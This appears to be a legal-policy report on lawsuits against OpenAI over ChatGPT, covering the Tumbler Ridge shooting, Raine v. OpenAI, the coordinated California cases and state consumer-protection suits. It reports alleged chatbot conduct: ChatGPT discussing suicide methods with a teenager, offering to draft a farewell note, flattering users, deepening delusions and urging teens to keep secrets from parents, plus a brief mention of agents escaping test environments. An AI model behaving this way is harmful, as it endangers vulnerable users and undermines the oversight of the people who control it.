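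Even if OpenAI had a duty to report, the families would have to show that a report would probably have prevented the deaths. In *Tarasoff*, the police detained the man who later killed her, but let him go. In Tumbler Ridge, officers would have had eight months to act and could have checked whether a troubled teenager had access to guns, so it is plausible, but far from certain, that a report would have prevented the deaths.

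### Missed threats and false alarms

OpenAI's reviewers have to decide whether to report a user without knowing whether that person will kill someone, and attackers are extremely rare among the users they see. The case for reporting therefore looks much stronger after a murder than it did when the reviewers had to decide.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 20 of whom are planning an attack. Software flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. Even with such an excellent detector, about 100,000 people would be wrongly flagged, and only about 1 in 5,600 flagged users would be planning an attack.

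Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. The table compares two rules they might follow. All the numbers, including those above, are invented.

| Result | Strict rule: refer only imminent threats | Loose rule: refer serious concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred to the police | 6 | 15 |
| Other people referred | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of referrals who are attackers | About 1 in 9 | About 1 in 68 |
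| Attackers nobody refers | 14 | 5 |

Under the loose rule, the police hear about nine more attackers and 950 more people who were not planning an attack, or about 106 such people for each extra attacker. If the police stop a third of the attackers they hear about, the rule prevents three more attacks, with roughly 320 mistaken referrals for each one.

Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what the police do. Preventing a school shooting is well worth 320 unnecessary phone calls from an officer trained in mental health, but somebody could get hurt if armed officers arrive unannounced at 320 homes. Some of the 950 may also need help even if they aren't planning an attack.

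This arithmetic is a strong argument against sending every automated flag to the police, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's decision in June 2025. By then, OpenAI had narrowed a huge number of users down to one account that a dozen employees thought worth discussing. A real threat was far more likely at that stage than among flagged users in general, though outsiders can't say how likely without knowing how many other accounts received the same attention and what those users went on to do.

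### The privacy objection

OpenAI has argued that referring users to the police too often can also cause harm. It told the Globe and Mail that a young person could suffer "distress" if officers showed up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that also represents the Raines. The concern is serious, even when weighed against eight deaths. Encounters between the police and people in a mental health crisis sometimes end in injury or death, and a record of a police visit can affect a teenager for years.

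People also need to be able to talk about frightening thoughts. Many have violent thoughts that they never intend to act on, and novelists and researchers write about violence for a living. If users believe that a dark message could get them reported to the police, some will stop confiding in a chatbot, including people who have nobody else to tell. A dissenting judge similarly argued in *Tarasoff* that patients would avoid treatment if therapists had to disclose what patients told them. The majority thought that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because warnings might save lives.

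The objection is stronger outside democracies. Chatbot companies operate in many countries, and a government that jails its critics could demand the same reporting channel that Canada wants but define a threat more broadly.

Even so, OpenAI should report some users to the police. Most of the loss of privacy comes from monitoring everyone's conversations, which OpenAI was already doing. Once several trained people have read an account and remain worried, reporting it does some harm to that user but adds little to the surveillance of everyone else. OpenAI could limit the harm by giving the police only the relevant messages and by publishing how many users it refers and how many referrals turn out to be justified. Those figures would also help show where the threshold for referral should be. In its February letter, OpenAI promised to work on transparency about its reports to the police.

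### The lawsuits and the unsealed chats

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack sued OpenAI on September 2, 2026. They allege that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia announced its own suit on September 21, when its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province.

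OpenAI responded to the victims' and families' lawsuits with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It says that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). This argument is reasonable, since the deaths, the witnesses and the police investigation are all there. The move would also suit OpenAI financially, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and rarely award punitive damages on the American scale. But OpenAI, a California company, made the decision not to call the police, and the province itself chose to sue in California.

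OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs secret. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of them released, finding that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons to seal them. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley answered that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

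She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons or explosives. She refused to redact possible sexual content, although the plaintiffs had asked her to, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The amended complaint became public on December 8 and included many of the exchanges.

The chats can show what Van Rootselaar wrote and how the model replied, but establishing what the investigators recommended and why managers refused would require OpenAI's internal messages and testimony from the people involved. The court has scheduled a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss for February 11, 2027.

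## The ChatGPT lawsuits in California and how they use internal warnings

By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the oldest, and later plaintiffs have borrowed much of its account of how OpenAI treated its safety staff.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. The *First Amended Complaint* says that he began confiding in the chatbot in late autumn 2024, and that by January 2025 it was discussing suicide methods with him. When he said he felt close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side of Adam he chose to show. Five days before Adam died, it offered to help him write a farewell note.

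Adam's parents sued on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In their first complaint, they alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Law. In the amended complaint, they allege that the system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted them.

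In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking. The table gives the rules as the complaint quotes them.

| Date | OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 8, 2024 | Give users space "to feel heard and understood," encourage them to seek support, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
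| February 12, 2025 | Do not encourage or enable self-harm, and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm"; self-harm no longer appears in the list of disallowed content |

These changes are well documented because OpenAI published the rules, but the Raines' reading of them is open to question. The Raines say the 2022 rule barred any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it. Someone who says they feel suicidal isn't asking for such content. A flat refusal could also leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. It is much harder to defend telling a chatbot never to quit a conversation about suicide, even one that is going very badly.

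The complaint's evidence that the changes affected Adam is weak. It alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February change, but also that the conversations were already dangerous in January. All of his regular use came after the May 2024 change, so there is no earlier period of regular use for comparison.

A rule change, too, counts as a warning only if someone at OpenAI objected to it or predicted the result. The Raines allege "on information and belief" that internal reports showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after May 2024. Such reports would be a better warning than anything known about the launch, because they would have described, before Adam died, the kind of harm the lawsuit is about. But they may not exist, since OpenAI's investigations team was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm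 in early 2025.

The February 2025 rules acknowledge that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions" and give self-harm instructions as an example.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Carrier Management (2025). The Raines' complaint supports the second point, because it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

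OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company attributed the harm partly to the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress," 1001rss reported. It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told PC Gamer and other outlets that this amounted to blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

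OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't see what came before and after each referral. According to the first complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and both sides' numbers may be right. The 100 referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT did not simply push Adam toward suicide. They also suggest that ChatGPT detected a crisis about 100 times and that OpenAI had not built it to do anything more than suggest help again.

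### The coordinated cases

On November 6, 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more suits. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. No published account of the May 2024 launch includes such a warning. Staff complained then about rushed testing. Almost a year later, testers disliked ChatGPT's flattery, but they were testing a different version. The allegation may combine the two complaints, or the lawyers may have a source they haven't disclosed.

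California allows one judge to manage similar cases from several counties, which saves lawyers from questioning the same witnesses repeatedly. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases on February 3 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13.) OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it and had a practical reason to, because the order paused every case, including theirs, until a new judge took over.

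The petition for coordination covered the first eight cases, all of which concern GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. Four rely partly on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The intent requirement is a serious obstacle for those plaintiffs, because a company that carelessly trains a model to agree with people has not deliberately encouraged suicide.

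In August 2026, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The warning made sense because the plaintiffs' lawyers had already disagreed over whether to coordinate at all.

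The number of cases had reached 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There was still no publicly reported trial date or ruling on whether the main claims are legally valid.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports his father saying that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot romanticised death when he said he was thinking about suicide that March. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so warnings about the GPT-4o launch are of little use to his family, who would need to show what OpenAI knew about a later model. Tech Justice Law (2026), which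 represents them, still says the coordinated proceeding is about GPT-4o.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, as Fortune reported, and its suit is among the coordinated cases. His estate sued separately in federal court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that second suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. The ruling was procedural, but the distinction also applies to warnings, since a tester's warning that a model could deepen a user's despair would not cover the risk of that user harming someone else.

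### What a warning adds to each claim

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs are applying familiar tort rules to a new kind of product. How much a warning helps them depends on the claim. OpenAI itself gave one such warning in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, where it wrote that a model with a memory could make users dependent.

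The Raines' negligence claim requires showing that harm of the same general kind as Adam's death was foreseeable, not that anyone predicted his death. The system card is strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw dependence but weak evidence that it foresaw suicide, because the passage doesn't mention suicide. To show that OpenAI foresaw suicide, the Raines could use Gretchen Krueger's tests of an earlier OpenAI model, which covered suicidal thoughts.

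California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under strict liability, neither test depends on what the company knew, so the Raines could win without evidence of an internal warning. But the second test depends partly on whether a safer design was feasible, and an internal warning can help show that one was. The system card linked dependence to the memory feature, which OpenAI could have left off by default. The Raines put more weight on another design, in which ChatGPT would end conversations about self-harm just as it refuses requests for copyrighted text.

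The second test also helps plaintiffs because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. OpenAI would find that harder if jurors had read the company's own description of the risk.

To prove failure to warn, the Raines must show that the danger was known or knowable when OpenAI distributed the product. The system card is most useful for this claim because it states a danger OpenAI knew about. OpenAI can reply that it told the public by publishing the card, but that reply is weak because few parents read technical reports on language models, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself carried no warning about dependence. The Raines must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. They say that, if warned, they would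 have stopped or supervised Adam's use, which is plausible.

The complaint also cites Altman's comment that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet." This is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew before Adam died. Altman made the comment three months later, in July 2025, and was referring to whether such conversations should be legally confidential.

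Punitive damages are the hardest to win. California's Civil Code requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the plaintiff's account must be highly probable, not just more likely than not. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The system card is only limited evidence of this, because OpenAI wrote that it wanted to investigate emotional reliance and then ran a study with MIT, which a company that consciously disregarded the risk would be unlikely to do. The Raines can answer that OpenAI kept memory on by default while it investigated.

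When the defendant is a company, the conscious disregard must also come from an officer, a director or a managing agent, someone senior enough to set company policy. A tester's knowledge doesn't count unless the tester told such a person. The 377 flags that no person saw don't count either, although they may help show in a negligence claim that OpenAI should have known.

This rule makes the allegation that Altman "personally overruled" the safety staff especially useful to the plaintiffs. As chief executive, he is an officer, so proof of what he knew would be proof of what the company knew. One anonymous source says it was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who refused to move the date. That would probably be just as useful against OpenAI, since she was an officer too, but it would weaken the case against Altman.

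A request for more testing time supports different claims than the system card does. If staff asked for more time and an officer refused, the refusal would be good evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of conscious disregard. It would add little to a failure-to-warn claim, because a team that wants more time to look for dangers has not yet found one that the company could warn customers about.

### The Garcia ruling

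The first important ruling came in the case over the death of Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in central Florida, allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character.AI for strict liability and negligence. She held that the chatbot was a product for claims about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July she refused to allow an early appeal.

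The ruling also shows that an alleged warning can help keep a company in a lawsuit, and subject to discovery, before anyone has proved it. Conway kept Google in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and had "actual knowledge" of the product's dangers, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia. Garcia settled in January 2026, so she never had to prove what she had alleged.

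Conway's decision does not bind Judge Schulman, who applies California law in a state court, and no appeals court has reviewed it. It is still the closest guide available to how a court might treat OpenAI's defences.

### OpenAI's defences

Causation is probably OpenAI's best defence. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. The Supreme Court of California also held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. In that case, the parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide had sued the pastors who counselled him. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is not a therapist either, and that it referred Adam to help anyway.

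The pastors were accused of doing too little, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively helped their son plan his death. A person's own act also need not break the chain of causation when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct dangerous, so a warning that a model might deepen a suicidal crisis would make it much harder for OpenAI to call the suicide unforeseeable. The Raines must then show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. Their son's earlier suicidal thoughts make this harder to prove but don't rule it out, because a product can make an existing illness worse.

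In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died by suicide. That is close to the number the ordinary suicide rate alone would produce, so the Raines' amended complaint overreaches when it treats his estimate as agreement that OpenAI faces an epidemic.

OpenAI's argument about misuse is weaker. Companies must design for misuse they can reasonably foresee, and OpenAI plainly expected suicidal users, because it wrote instructions for how ChatGPT should talk to them. OpenAI can fairly point out that Adam broke its rules and tried to get around its safeguards, but a ban on suicidal use in the terms of service doesn't protect a 16-year-old in a crisis. The defence could still save OpenAI money, because California juries can reduce an award by the user's share of the fault.

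OpenAI has also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. This federal law protects online services from being sued as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT's replies derive from other people's writing and the user's own messages. But ChatGPT composes new sentences, and the law does not protect a company from suits over content it helped create. This defence should fail for most of what ChatGPT told Adam, unless a court reads the law very broadly.

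The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court worried that artists would censor themselves if they could be held liable for how a troubled listener responded. OpenAI could argue that people have the same right to receive a chatbot's words, including dark ones about death, as they do to hear music.

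Osbourne, however, recorded a song for the general public and knew nothing about that listener, whereas ChatGPT replied to one boy who had told it that he was suicidal. A court could hold OpenAI liable for ChatGPT's replies to him without making novelists or musicians liable for their work. Plaintiffs have a stronger case when they challenge features such as memory, or the lack of any way to end a conversation, than when they challenge particular sentences.

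Schulman will also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict liability applies to products and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service." A California state judge gave that position some support in 2023 by dismissing a design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product." That year, a federal judge in California instead considered each feature of the social media platforms separately, much as Conway later did with Character.AI.

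The feature-by-feature approach makes more sense for a chatbot, because ChatGPT's advice resembles a service, while its memory setting is a design choice that OpenAI made once for everyone. National Law Review adds that no engineer programs a particular reply, so it is hard to trace a bad reply to a defect. But engineers do choose how to train the model, and OpenAI traced the flattery of April 2025 partly to a reward based on users' ratings.

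If OpenAI wins this argument, the strict liability claims would fail and the plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence. Internal warnings would then become more important, because negligence depends largely on what the company knew and how it responded.

### How a warning becomes evidence

In discovery, the plaintiffs can ask OpenAI for records such as Slack messages about the April 2025 update or emails about the GPT-4o launch date, and then question the people who wrote and received them. The lawyers who sought coordination expected to question at least 20 company witnesses, along with 15 experts and 25 others. Murphy's February order barred motions over discovery disputes until the new judge arrived, so before then the plaintiffs could not force OpenAI to hand over anything it withheld.

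Courts can order disclosure quickly when the need is urgent. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand over an alleged stalker's chat logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Chat logs are easy to identify, but finding one tester's objection among terabytes of company messages takes much longer, and the two sides can argue for months over search terms.

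OpenAI can make requests as well. It asked the Raines for photographs, eulogies and guest lists from memorial events for Adam, Windows Central reported. The company may want to find people who knew how he was feeling, which would support its argument that others failed to respond. The request was still cruel to grieving parents, and it could discourage other families from suing.

Companies in a lawsuit usually hand over sensitive records under a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers read them but not publish them. California courts apply a stricter standard to sealing documents filed as evidence. The judge must find an interest strong enough to override the public's right of access, and must seal no more than necessary. A serious warning could therefore stay in the lawyers' files for years and become public only when someone used it in a motion or at trial.

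OpenAI can withhold some communications under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential exchanges with a lawyer for legal advice. If a safety researcher asked the company's lawyers whether a launch was legal, the plaintiffs probably can't read the message. But copying a lawyer on an ordinary email about test results doesn't make the email privileged. Facts are never privileged, so the plaintiffs can still ask the researcher what the tests found.

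The rule against hearsay may also apply to a document. It generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. If a tester wrote to a manager, "This model will make suicidal users worse," the plaintiffs could use the message to show that the manager had been warned, because that doesn't depend on whether the tester was right. They would need other evidence, such as the test results or the tester's own testimony, to prove that the model was dangerous.

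The main exception is for a party's own statements. If Altman wrote an email refusing extra time for testing, the plaintiffs could use it against him to prove that he refused. They could also use OpenAI's published admission that releasing the April 2025 update was "the wrong call" against the company, because the company authorised it. California is stricter than the federal courts about statements by other employees. A federal court generally admits an employee's statement against the company if it concerned the employee's job, while a California court also requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company on the subject. A junior tester usually lacks that authority, so a tester's message could be used to prove more in Soelberg's federal case than in his mother's case in state court.

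These rules make the best-known quotations the hardest to use as evidence. For example, a newspaper quoted an anonymous source as saying that OpenAI planned a launch party before knowing whether GPT-4o was safe. Plaintiffs can't use the article to prove that this is true. They would have to find the person who said it or obtain the party invitations.

### What plaintiffs have proved so far

No jury has heard any of the coordinated cases, so the plaintiffs have not yet proved anything at trial. The table shows the status of the main factual claims.

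| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025 | Published documents show the changes, but not that they affected Adam Raine |
| OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests before launching GPT-4o | A representative of the testing team told the press so, but not under oath |
| OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts | OpenAI has admitted this publicly |
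| Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time in May 2024 | Pleaded, without a named witness or a document |
| Internal data showed more users in crisis after May 2024 | Pleaded "on information and belief" |
| ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death | Pleaded by his parents and denied by OpenAI |

Discovery could settle the claims about Altman and the internal data fairly easily. The claim about Altman depends on messages among a small group of people over a few weeks in the spring of 2024. For the claim about the data, OpenAI would need to produce any reports on users' mental health that it compiled between May 2024 and Adam's death in April 2025, or confirm under oath that it had none.

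## How state attorneys general and regulators use what companies knew

A family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot helped cause it, but a state suing under its consumer protection law can often win by showing that the company misled the public. The state's lawyers compare what the company said about its product with what it knew, as New Mexico did with Meta and Kentucky is trying to do with Character.AI. Internal warnings help show what the company knew.

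### What Florida has to prove

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida's *Complaint* (2026) also names Altman as a defendant and makes ten claims, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

Deception is probably the easiest claim to prove, because a court can find an advertisement misleading without deciding what caused anyone's death. Florida has to identify a statement, omission or practice that was "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances," to the consumer's detriment.

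OpenAI could break this rule without knowing that its statement was false. Its knowledge matters mainly for the penalty, because Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so proof that somebody warned the managers would help Florida but isn't essential. This standard is much easier to meet than the one the families in California face for punitive damages.

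Proof that ChatGPT caused harm matters more for the other claims. Florida argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair because they caused substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably have avoided, so it will need evidence that ChatGPT hurt people. Six claims fall outside the Act, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and most of them resemble the families' claims. Florida could lose those six because it can't prove ChatGPT caused harm and still win on deception.

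The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each misleading advertisement, 30 advertisements would cost OpenAI at most $300,000. Counting one for each user would raise the maximum to $10 billion for a million users, and Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts the possible penalties in the billions, which assumes a method closer to counting users.

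### The statements Florida calls deceptive

The complaint challenges claims about ChatGPT's abilities as well as its safety.

| What OpenAI or Altman said | Florida's objection |
|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Using ChatGPT can lead teenagers to self-harm and behavioural addiction |
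| Social media posts promoting ChatGPT for managing health | ChatGPT gives wrong medical advice, and a Texas teenager died after it allegedly told him a combination of drugs was safe |
| GPT-5 is like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT is often inaccurate |

The sentence about OpenAI's mission is a weak basis for a legal claim. Courts usually treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and a company can sincerely consider safety central and still handle it badly.

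The sentence about teenagers is the strongest target because it is addressed to parents and makes a testable claim. Florida cites a study in which researchers posing as teenagers obtained personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. It also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check ages. If that is right, "by default" is misleading, because ChatGPT can't apply special protections to a teenager it takes for an adult. Florida could make this argument without citing any internal warning.

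Timing is a problem for the state, though. The study dates from August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Florida's lawyers found the post about teenagers online in June 2026, more than three months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Warnings from 2024 about GPT-4o are weak evidence that OpenAI knew a claim about a much later product was false. Internal test scores from the weeks when OpenAI published the post would be far more relevant.

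OpenAI can also argue that it disclosed the risks. The chat window displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the company publishes long reports on its models' flaws. Florida replies that the advertisements don't mention errors. The notice is a reasonable warning that ChatGPT may get a date wrong, but it wouldn't lead a parent to expect ChatGPT to encourage self-harm. Meta made a similar argument about disclosure in New Mexico, and the jury rejected it.

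### The warnings Florida cites

Florida's lawyers say that they have personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and rely on "information and belief" for everything else. They can therefore fairly easily prove what the company said, but most of their evidence of what it knew comes from journalism, testimony in other cases and OpenAI's own publications. The complaint quotes no document that the state obtained from OpenAI.

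OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, one of the better sources on what companies knew, said that the model, given unsafe input, "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes." This shows that OpenAI knew of the problem in general terms, but because the report was public, OpenAI can also cite it to argue that the company hid nothing.

Florida's complaint cites an email from Jan Leike to OpenAI's board, which the New Yorker reported in April 2026. Leike wrote that the company was putting products and revenue first, with "alignment and safety coming third." Because the email is an internal warning from a senior employee to the board, it is better evidence of what the board knew than his public posts. But it concerns the company's priorities, and the complaint supports it with figures about research on future AI systems. OpenAI had promised that research 20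 percent of its computing power and allegedly provided 1 or 2 percent.

Two other episodes concern Altman's honesty about safety reviews. In December 2022 he allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and the directors learned that it had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly said the company's top lawyer had advised that a model needed no review, and the lawyer replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression." If these accounts are accurate, they are good evidence that Altman knew some reviews were incomplete. That matters to the attempt to hold him personally liable, but it doesn't show he knew ChatGPT was dangerous to people in distress.

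These episodes best fit Florida's allegation that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately, but the complaint quotes no advertisement that makes this claim. The closest thing is the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promised to test for catastrophic risks, but a parent choosing a homework helper is unlikely to have read it.

The complaint also repeats the allegation that Altman "personally overruled" staff before GPT-4o's launch, again without a source. A footnote adds that the rushed review led Ilya Sutskever and Leike to leave, although elsewhere Florida cites the deposition in which Sutskever gave a different reason.

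Florida also leaves out the best-documented warnings. It quotes OpenAI's first post about the sycophantic update of April 2025, but not the second, in which the company admitted releasing the update despite its testers' doubts. It doesn't mention Gretchen Krueger's tests or the passage on emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card. Those sources would be more useful than the several pages on Altman's history at an earlier company.

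In its design defect claim, Florida argues that OpenAI could have reduced the harm by listening to its scientists and keeping its safety teams. This argument treats a better process as if it were a better product. To use a warning as evidence of a safer design, the state would need to show what the scientists recommended changing in ChatGPT.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks damages, civil penalties, and orders that would stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press on the day Florida sued, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In September, Florida also asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development during the case. The Florida Attorney General says the state opened a separate criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed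 the Florida State University gunman's chats. Criminal investigators may be able to obtain internal records before the civil case reaches discovery.

### The suits that followed in October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

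Arkansas most directly accuses OpenAI of knowing about ChatGPT's risks. Its attorney general, Tim Griffin, said OpenAI represented ChatGPT as safe but "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations" (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). OpenAI would probably agree that it knew of limitations, since it publishes lists of them. The dispute will be over whether it knew of dangers serious enough to make its public assurances misleading.

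Arkansas is seeking fines of $10,000 per violation, doubled if the victim was elderly or had a disability, Stan reports. It also wants tests of OpenAI's most advanced models halted until independent monitors have approved the company's safeguards. The state made that request in response to incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their test environments. Halting tests would do little for someone who gets bad medical advice from the version of ChatGPT already on sale.

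OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT has parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version for teenagers. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are reassuring about most teenagers, but not about the few who confide in it for hours. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company." That is a fair request, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

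Other states may bring similar suits. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes how states can adapt Kentucky's theories to their own consumer and privacy laws. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported that Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World unofficially counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in the United States. Its list of states may contain errors, because its link for a Pennsylvania suit against OpenAI leads to a complaint about Character.AI.

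The number of suits puts pressure on OpenAI to settle. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over social media addiction by settling claims from nearly every state, for what Levy puts at $18 billion. A settlement can keep damaging documents out of court, but states can insist on publication. Their 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry required the companies to put millions of pages of internal records online. A similar condition in a chatbot settlement would show the public what testers had said.

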